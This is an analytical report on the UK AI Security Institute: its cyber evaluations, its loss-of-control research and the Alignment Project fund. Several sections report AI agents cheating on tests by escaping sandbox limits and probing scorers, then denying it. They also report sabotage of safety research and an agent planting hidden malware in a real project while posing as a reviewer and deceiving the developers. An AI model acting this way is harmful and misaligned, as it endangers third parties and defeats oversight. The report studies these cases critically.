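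AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. It calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so AISI needed harder tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities.

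### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts is an observed rate of 30%, but with so few attempts, the model's true rate could be much lower or higher. If the true rate were 65%, the model would have only about a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer, and if it were about 7%, the model would have about the same chance of succeeding three times or more. Rates outside those limits make the result even less likely, so the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%.

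The newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10 gives an interval of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone could produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time, so the doubling from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes an improvement more plausible. The average number of steps is usually more informative than the number of finishes because it also includes progress made in failed attempts.

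A perfect score leaves less doubt, but still some. A model with a true success rate of p has a p¹² chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. At a rate of 90%, that chance is 28%, so a model that fails one time in ten would quite often look perfect over twelve runs. The chance falls to 2.5% at a rate of about 74%, so 12 successes in 12 runs gives an interval of about 74% to 100% for the true rate.

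Both calculations assume the runs are independent and nothing changes between them. They don't show whether the simulated network resembles a real one, and more runs wouldn't help with that. AISI seems well aware of at least the first problem, since in 2026 it released a tool that keeps an evaluation running where the uncertainty is still large and stops it where the estimate has settled.

### "Zero Energy"

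AISI spent five months building its next hard range, "Zero Energy", with SpecterOps, an American security company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, runs protective software on its machines and keeps a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI built weaknesses into "The Last Ones" but deliberately planted no route through "Zero Energy". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI.

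AISI told the models to obtain the password hash of the research network's chief administrator account and gave them no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows systems an attacker can sometimes use it in place of the password.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
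| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its technical report describes both Astra models forming hypotheses about the hardened systems, testing them with experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

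AISI attached a long list of caveats, the most awkward being that it had set up a router wrongly. The fault let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the company's outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that they started from "a position of assumed compromise", though without any login credentials. The result shows little about whether a model could get into such a network from outside. It is still good evidence of progress between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time. AISI plans to correct the fault and test models starting both outside and inside the network.

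The lack of human defenders matters at least as much. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms, and a typical successful run lasted at least as long as a security team's full shift. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

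AISI had also disabled OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. This makes the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra less worrying, but the reassurance probably won't last long. Haigh expects open models with comparable abilities during 2027, and developers can't enforce safeguards on copies running on other people's computers.

Several other conditions made the network easier to break into than a real one might be. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Some of these differences may have made it harder to attack, since real companies have forgotten old machines and careless staff. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into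 some British company networks unaided. AISI expects the models can do more than it measured if they have better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human to steer them.

The runs took place offline, and AISI monitored the models separately to keep them within the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. This set-up was more cautious than the internet-connected one AISI had used in the summer.

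### Biology and safeguards

AISI publishes much less about how well particular models can help with biological weapons. This is harder to interpret than the gap in 2025, because a detailed account of where a model helps could be useful to someone planning an attack. Its recent posts have concentrated on protections. On 26 October 2026 it published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous data before training. It found this filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable" against fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with a copy can do. A second study that day tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper. If they can, restricting downloads of such a tool protects less than its makers hope.

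AISI's work on the safeguards of frontier models continued through the renaming. It published principles for evaluating safeguards ten days before it changed its name, and in May 2025 it published a worked example of how a developer could use the results to argue that a model is safe enough. OpenAI has described joint red-teaming of its protections against biological misuse, in which testers attacked the protections with OpenAI's permission to find weak points. AISI's assessment of GPT-5.5 also covered safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

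In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems that AISI had tried.

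## Did the word "security" push out work on loss of control?

AISI published far more about loss of control after the renaming than before it. The fear in February 2025 was that a "security" institute would study criminals and spies and neglect AI systems that cause trouble on their own, and Fortune's early inference along these lines was wrong. In July 2026, AISI had to deal with a small loss-of-control case itself, when AI agents it was testing began deceiving real people on the internet.

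### The research agenda before and after

In 2023 the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included both safety and security in the institute's scope. AISI's early plan, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, included a workstream on autonomous systems, which would test whether models could copy themselves online or deceive people. Another workstream, led by the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, covered effects on society. By November 2024 AISI had tests for autonomous systems and societal effects, as well as for misuse and safeguards.

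Less than four weeks after the renaming, *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" among the risks AISI wanted to reduce. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* addressed this risk more fully in May 2025.

| Subject | Under the old name | May 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Tested | Kept |
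| Chemical and biological misuse | Tested | Kept, under "dual-use science" |
| Autonomous systems | Tested | Kept |
| Control and alignment | Studied through safety cases | A team for each |
| Effects on society | One workstream | Two: societal resilience and human influence |
| Other crime | No separate programme | New |
| Bias | In the founding remit | Absent |

Work on bias is the only clear loss, since there was no programme on freedom of speech to close. The agenda's list of large-scale social risks includes overreliance on AI, unstable markets and job losses, but not discrimination.

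The new control team works on ways to restrict and oversee AI systems so that even misaligned ones don't do damage. AISI wants these methods to keep working as models approach or pass human ability in every area. The alignment team works on the harder question of how to build systems that don't try to cause harm. On the forum LessWrong, AISI described this team's subject as systems that autonomously pursue a harmful course of action and "are not under human control".

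A lot of the alignment team's work is theoretical computer science, which has little in common with police work. One line of research concerns debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge an answer too complicated to check directly. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth. But a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute, and AISI wants to find conditions under which this strategy fails. It also looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, or proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training runs to convergence. Such a proof is of little use if training stops too early, so the team also needs experimental evidence that real training gets close enough to convergence.

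AISI's output is better evidence than its agenda, which is only a plan, or its list of teams, which doesn't show how many people are on each. Under the old name, AISI mentioned loss of control in the summary of only one blog post, about safety cases, in August 2024. Between the renaming and the end of October 2026, it published at least fifteen posts mainly about AI systems that act against instructions or escape oversight. They include posts about a test of whether models can break out of the sealed environments that testers run them in, and about a software library for experiments on control.

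Some of that increase would have happened whatever the institute was called. AISI published more on every subject, and the models of 2026 could act on their own for hours, so there was more misbehaviour to study. Still, the pessimists had predicted a decrease.

### Persuasion and influence

AISI also continued to study how AI affects people's opinions, although the word "security" describes this work only loosely. It published a large study of persuasion by conversational AI in *Science* in December 2025. In April 2026 it reported that the way users phrase their input affects how readily a model tells them what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. In June it released a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, covering speech and text in five languages.

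The human influence team also studies the one-sided emotional bonds people form with chatbots and whether taking a model's advice on health or relationships leaves them better off, neither of which has to involve a criminal.

One of the studies in AISI's agenda is linked to loss of control, though. In it, a "detective" chats with another player, who may have been told to lie, and tries to work out that player's gender. An AI can play either role. AISI wrote that the skills this takes, such as reading a person's intentions and manipulating them towards a goal, are a critical link in the chain of events that could lead to loss of control. That looked fairly speculative in May 2025, but fourteen months later an agent in one of AISI's own cyber tests used fake identities to pressure a programmer.

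### What models do when nobody asks

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) acknowledges that tests of what models will do, rather than what they can do, are at an early stage.

In April 2026 AISI tested whether recent Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, and was much more likely to produce output that misrepresented its own written reasoning. Opus 4.7 showed neither problem. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that the models might have behaved differently because they noticed they were being evaluated. Almost any test of this sort has that second limitation, which makes good results harder to trust than bad ones.

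The July 2026 cheating study partly avoids the difficulty because AISI found the behaviour in ordinary cyber tests. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI defined cheating as any shortcut that went outside a task's scope or that the rules expressly banned. It ran each of five models 475 times.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
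|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

That is about 260 runs with cheating in total. Some models searched the web for the answer, and others got round the limits of the sandbox or probed the software scoring them. When AISI asked afterwards, the models acknowledged less than half the time that what they had done was wrong.

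The gap between the top and bottom models in the table is probably real. With 475 runs per model, the 95% intervals are roughly 11–17% for the top model and 5–10% for the bottom one. The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be chance, so there's no sign here that newer versions cheat more or less.

Cheating on a test is far less serious than a catastrophe, but it is misbehaviour with no human wrongdoer. AISI found it during security tests and published it when it could have discarded the spoiled runs. The agents' denials matter more than the rates of cheating, because people who rely on an agent's account of its own work would miss more than half of the cheating.

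### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released in August, describes worse behaviour by its agents, which began four days after AISI published the cheating study. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on the two simulated networks, 122 times in total. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

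Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the five other models. These are poor estimates of how often the models misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, inviting other agents on the same task to collaborate. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

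In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attacked a real open-source project unrelated to the test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent mistook two developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. It then submitted a change to their code that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained hidden malware. It used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change, and it emailed the developers, urging them to approve it.

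Another GitHub user publicly called the code malicious. The agent denied this, then replaced the code with another malicious version, claiming to have fixed an accident. AISI says the agent also considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

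AISI said in August that it could not be certain whether the agent knew its targets were real, and the agent's written reasoning has evidence for both answers. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the agent initially rejected one method because causing real harm was "completely off the table". Later it wrote that it was working on the real GitHub and that the consequences were genuine, and it kept going. But it also seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test scenario.

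The case is harder to excuse than some others from the same summer, because AISI had given its agents internet access. In four incidents that Anthropic reported separately, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Claude therefore had a decent reason to think that nothing it touched was real.

### How much of it was AISI's fault

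AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber filters and opened the internet connection. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it points out that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

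The monitoring was also poor. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no system for monitoring evaluations as they ran, and its general security monitoring caught the behaviour.

Obsolete praised the 35-page technical report as "admirably thorough" but asked why AISI was running internet-connected cyber tests without better controls four days after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The question is fair, and more awkward because AISI's cheating study had just reported that every model it checked would break the rules of a cyber test. AISI conceded that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

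This incident partly met the usual definition of loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' intentions, but the operators stopped them easily once they looked. The agents used the methods of a criminal hacker, including phishing and malicious code. The incident is relevant to the Center for AI Policy's argument that "security" implies an adversary and so leaves out accidents, because here the adversary was the AI system itself, and the staff who caught it were looking for intruders and leaks.

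### Why Mythos 5 kept going

On 23 October AISI published a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 had attacked the project. According to The Indian Express (2026), the researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, as if it were partway through the task. They then either let it carry on or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to say plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

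The edit did not change how often the model attacked. When asked directly, the model often agreed that attacking would cause harm, but it still attacked. It often reasoned incorrectly that the target must be simulated, which made the attack seem harmless.

AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it continue with its task. The best evidence is that the errors all went one way. Mythos 5 never mistook a simulated target for a real one, which a model that was simply confused about what was real should sometimes have done. Less capable Anthropic models showed the pattern less often. AISI also found similar unsanctioned behaviour in other models, including GPT-6 Astra. It had reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was more prone to such attacks in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models.

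Anthropic ran its own replays. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from a particular point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% applies only once an agent has reached that point, so it isn't the chance that Mythos 5 will attack somebody during a cyber test. Most of AISI's 43 runs with the model never went wrong. The comparison between models is more useful. The other three faced a similar situation and usually didn't attack, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation.

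I would put less weight on the model's stated reasons.

AISI cautions that a model's written reasoning can't establish what drove its actions, and that finding out would take more experiments and information about the model's training. The study also covers only cyber tests. The replays were presumably simulations, and a model that suspected this may have acted differently than it would have on a live project.

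### Anthropic's response and the pause

Anthropic first responded in August by saying that the test conditions didn't reflect its standard models and that the normal protections were off, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. It also opened an internal review. Later it accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports. In simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with the newer Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. This is a big improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a model left to run unattended.

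In October Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It also acknowledged that one of its AI-based monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's false reasoning made the attack look justified. Both statements can be true if other monitors would have caught it. Anthropic added that the failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents, which goes further than its August statement.

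AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. About two months later, on 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most evaluation work, which implies that some testing was still on hold. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had by then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations and changed how it designs them. It described this work as one phase of a longer job. In August, it had also said that it was arranging an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

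AISI's concern with oversight extends beyond its own tests. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### Did alignment survive only as "security"?

A pessimist could still object that alignment work survived only because officials could describe it as security. There is some evidence for this. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI asks applicants for alignment research grants how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security". In a factsheet, the UK government mentions its funding of research on loss of control right after its work with the security agencies. When AISI advertised jobs on a new team studying the risks of AI agents, including loss of control,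 it promised that the team would draw on the national security community. Work on bias, which is much harder to describe as security, was dropped.

But AISI hasn't applied the word "security" strictly. Its sycophancy study and its pilot study of whether AI makes office workers more productive would both be hard to defend as security work. Its agenda is also inconsistent about which risks qualify. In one place AISI says it considers risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security, and in another it says "and". Under the "or" wording, alignment qualifies even if it isn't counted as a security issue.

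Work on loss of control also fits within a security institute's remit. An AI agent that plants malicious code in someone else's project is plainly a security problem, whether or not a person told it to. After the incident, AISI wrote that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authority inside a laboratory, as well as from people misusing public models.

The objection is more convincing about the future. The work on honesty in superintelligent systems concerns machines that don't exist yet, and nobody can name an attack it would have stopped. Slow harms, such as a society coming to depend on AI systems it doesn't understand, have no attacker. If a later minister took "security" to mean only protection from hackers and terrorists, these subjects would be the easiest to cut, and AISI has no founding statute to protect them.

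## What does the Alignment Project pay for, and whose money is it?

The Alignment Project is a research fund that AISI launched on 30 July 2025, five months after the institute was renamed. It pays people outside government to work on alignment and control, which pessimists expected a "security" institute to neglect. By February 2026 it had raised £27 million and AISI had announced 60 grants. Some of the money comes from companies whose models AISI tests. Ministers promised a second round for summer 2026, but it had not opened by mid-August.

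In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), Peter Kyle said that getting AI to behave as people want was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one". This overstates the institute's early work on alignment, about which it published very little, but the statement shows that the minister now counted alignment as part of the institute's job. His department also promoted the fund as good for growth, arguing that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

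### What applicants could get

AISI set two research questions, which match the work of its own control and alignment teams. The first is how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and the second is how to design systems that don't try. If a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers, an answer to the first might be a monitor that blocks the agent from copying itself to an outside machine. An answer to the second might be a way of training the agent so that it never attempts this.

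Grants normally ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and the backers said they might consider larger ones. University researchers, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. The UK government's online grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, warned that companies would face extra terms. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered up to £5 million in computing credits, because experiments on large models cost more than most university departments can afford. Private investors offered venture capital to start-ups with alignment products to sell.

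Applicants also got help from AISI's alignment team. According to The Alignment Project's *How to apply*, each shortlisted team would spend four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors would then judge it. AISI pays its grants monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. This protects public money but is awkward for a small non-profit with no reserves. AISI allowed advance payment only in exceptional cases.

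### From 800 applications to 60 projects

Applicants had six weeks to apply. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them based on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Ministers announced 60 winners in eight countries on 20 February 2026, as an international AI summit in India ended.

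About 7.5% of applicants got a grant. Only about one in eight reached the shortlist, but three in five of the shortlisted teams succeeded. The published timetable allowed AISI a week for the first stage. If the staff kept to it, they had to read more than 100 proposals a day, and they probably missed some good ones. The timetable also scheduled decisions for November 2025, three months before the announcement.

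The number of applications is evidence against one of the pessimists' worries, that the new name would drive away researchers who cared about loss of control. But applying for a grant is a much smaller commitment than taking a job at AISI, and people will apply for £1 million whether or not they like the funder's name.

### Was £27 million the fund or the awards?

Official descriptions of the £27 million differ. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) described it as the money "available" for alignment research, and the Alignment Project has described itself as a fund of that size. By 13 August, AISI had written on the project's website that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

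Both descriptions can be right. OpenAI said when it joined that its contribution would let AISI fund more of the proposals it had already vetted "in the current round", so at least that money was meant for that round. The £27 million was therefore the size of the fund in February, and AISI had very probably committed all of it to the first round by August. "Over 60" suggests it added a few projects in between.

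If 60 projects shared the whole sum, they got an average of £450,000 each. The average in cash may be lower, because the total may include Amazon's computing credits. If £5 million of it was credits, the cash average was about £370,000.

### Four of the projects

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building what it calls Scientist AI. Developers train ordinary language models on web text that includes lies, sales talk and manipulation, and the models can learn to produce all three. LawZero wants its system to keep track of where each statement came from and how much to trust it. If a supplement company's website says that a pill cures diabetes, the system should learn that the company makes this claim, but not that the pill works.

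Scientist AI has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should have no aims of its own, and a checker without aims has no motive to deceive anybody. But readable messages help only if they reflect what the components are computing, and AISI's study of Mythos 5 found that the model's written reasoning repeatedly led it to convenient mistakes. AISI says the project lays "essential groundwork" for aligning superintelligent systems, though the design still has to be tested.

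The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that people with private information and their own interests behave as the designer wants. A standard example is a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by lying about what the item is worth to them, so the seller gets honest bids without knowing those values beforehand. An overseer of an AI system has a similar problem, because the system may have much more information than the overseer about what it has done.

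Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues are modelling how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time and the downsides of this. They are also studying "memory design". A developer can interview an AI system, make it forget the interview, then interview it again and compare the answers, which an interrogator can't do with a human suspect. The economists hope to find out when such forgetting helps the overseer. Mechanism design usually assumes that agents have stable aims and respond sensibly to incentives, and it is uncertain how well this describes a language model.

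Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on the training process. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, with a procedure called an optimiser, until the model makes few mistakes. Many different settings of the numbers can do equally well on the training data. One might produce an honest model and another a model that says whatever its graders like to hear, and nobody can currently predict which one the optimiser will reach.

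Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, comes from physics. A conventional optimiser is a bit like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which stops in a hollow that depends on where it started. A ball that conserves its energy keeps moving, and physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. Silverstein and Ganguli want to know whether this predictability holds when they train models of a meaningful size, and whether they can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions, which may be more complicated than misaligned ones. The second step could easily fail, because knowing how likely a model is to end up in a region is only useful if researchers can also tell which regions contain the aligned models.

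A fourth project addresses the risk that models notice they are being tested, which limited AISI's sabotage tests of Claude models. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, are studying this test awareness with a grant that pays five researchers full time for two years. They plan to train "model organisms", which are models given a deliberate flaw for study, and to look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal workings. They will also try to suppress it by steering, which means altering those workings while the model runs.

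This one seems the most likely of the four to be useful soon. AISI could apply a reliable detector of test awareness to the next model it receives, whereas the other three could take years to affect how anyone trains or tests a frontier model. The Tübingen team has promised to release its benchmarks, methods and code openly.

### First results, and no second round

Papers funded by the project have started to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. Midtraining comes between a model's first training on general text and the later training that turns it into an assistant. Some developers use it to teach a model how it should behave. One worry is that what the model learns won't carry over to new situations.

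Bergemann and Morris have also written a paper with Andrew Koh called *Mechanism design for alignment and control*, which is nearly the title of their grant. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), another September paper, cites it and covers the debate method that AISI's alignment team also studies. Australia's industry department paid for the debate paper in collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Both also back the Alignment Project, but the fund doesn't appear in the paper's acknowledgements, so this may have been separate money.

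It is too early to judge the fund fairly by its results, and it will be until at least 2028. AISI announced the grants in February 2026, the Tübingen project runs for two years, and theoretical work often takes longer than planned.

The second round is a worse sign. In February, the government said the round would open that summer, and the fund's website still said so in March. By 13 August, AISI had changed the text to say it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the site.

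The simplest explanation is that AISI had spent the money. Another is that it had lost the staff it needed to run a second round. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two members of the alignment team that ran the fund set up Resolution, a non-profit research organisation based mainly in Berkeley, and more of the team were to join them. The sponsor system relies on experienced alignment researchers who can spend weeks on each applicant, so their departure would have made a second round harder to run even if AISI had the money. Either way, the pessimists can fairly say that a single round of grants isn't a lasting commitment.

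### Who pays

AISI leads the fund, but it has raised money from other governments, companies and philanthropists. Only OpenAI's share is public.

| Announced | Sum | Backers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over £15m between them | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, AWS, Anthropic, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund |
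| February 2026 | £5.6m | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | About £6.4m between them | Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

UK Research and Innovation is Britain's main public research funder, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the government's agency for risky research. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation. The £6.4 million is the part of February's £12 million increase that didn't come from OpenAI, and some of it may have come from earlier backers giving more.

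OpenAI therefore provided about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the increase. If the total includes Amazon's £5 million of credits, the two companies provided up to 39% of the fund. The share from AI companies could be higher, since Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions are unknown. The government did not state the British taxpayer's share in either of its two announcements, which is odd for a programme that ministers present as a national achievement.

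### Company money and independence

OpenAI and Anthropic are paying into a fund run by the institute that tests their models. Before the fund existed, Heidy Khlaaf called for evaluators insulated from industry partnerships, and that call applies here. An official who hopes for another £5.6 million from a company next year has some reason to be lenient with it this year. The research could suffer too, because a company would be funding work that might find its whole approach to alignment hopeless.

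OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. The timing supports this, since AISI had published its research priorities and closed applications months before OpenAI joined, and OpenAI's money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer the grant. OpenAI argues that outside researchers are better placed than companies to try conceptual and theoretical ideas, including ones that would matter only if today's methods stop working.

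That is a good answer for OpenAI's contribution to the first round. It is a weaker answer for the fund as a whole, because *How to apply* says that each funder may score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to its grants. A company that joined at the start could in principle have paid only for research it liked. There is no sign that any did, but outsiders can't check without knowing which backer paid for which project. The ELLIS Institute named the British science department as the source of its grant, and AISI could easily publish the same information for the other grants.

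The advisory board raises a similar problem. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) pointed out that one adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of OpenAI, which had not yet contributed. Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. The field is small, and a board with no such ties would have to leave out many of the people who know the subject best. The advisers' published role is to guide the fund's direction, while reviewers and the moderation board assess the proposals. But AISI chose LawZero as the first of three projects to showcase, and its announcement names Bengio as LawZero's founder without mentioning that he advises the fund.

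Irving and his co-founders started Resolution outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell" if they find only evidence that alignment is hard, and they think this is easier from outside. They also believe safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. If they are right about the narrowing, the fund's support for economists and physicists is valuable even when a company pays for it.

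### How big is £27 million?

The Alignment Project is much larger than AISI's other grant programmes. The government announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the 2024 Seoul summit, before the institute was renamed. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, they gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, so they cost at most £4 million. They pay for research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems as these come to rely on AI. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, three weeks after the renaming, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. AISI's *Grants* lists cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to get past safeguards among the fund's subjects, which are closer to what the new name led people to expect.

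The fund was also large compared with philanthropic funding when it began. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main backer, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. AISI started with £15 million (about $20 million), though this was spread over more than one year. British public money for this kind of research also came from ARIA, which had announced a larger sum, £59 million, for its Safeguarded AI project in 2024.

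A year later the comparison had reversed. In July 2026 Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, promised Resolution $160 million. Its chief executive described this in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) as Coefficient's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base grant and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The base grant alone is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million ($36 million), and it goes to one organisation. Resolution also got its answer within six weeks of the first conversation, while AISI took almost seven months from launching its fund to announcing the grants.

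Both sums are small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and training a frontier model has become far more expensive since. The Alignment Project's entire budget, which funds 60 teams, would have covered about a third of GPT-4's training. This matters less for Bergemann and Morris, who can do much of their work with little funding beyond a few salaries. Silverstein and Ganguli have to train models to find out whether their method works, and even the largest grant would not pay for models anywhere near the size of those they ultimately want to make predictable.

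## Did the American centre keep testing, and does it still publish?

The US centre almost certainly kept testing frontier models after its 2025 renaming, and by May 2026 it had announced agreements with more developers than ever. But it seems to have published no evaluation devoted to a named American model since December 2024, six months before it dropped "safety" from its name. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, but it published two reports on Chinese models the following month.

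### From two agreements to five

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. This access led to the joint tests with AISI later that year. The Trump administration renegotiated the agreements rather than letting them lapse.

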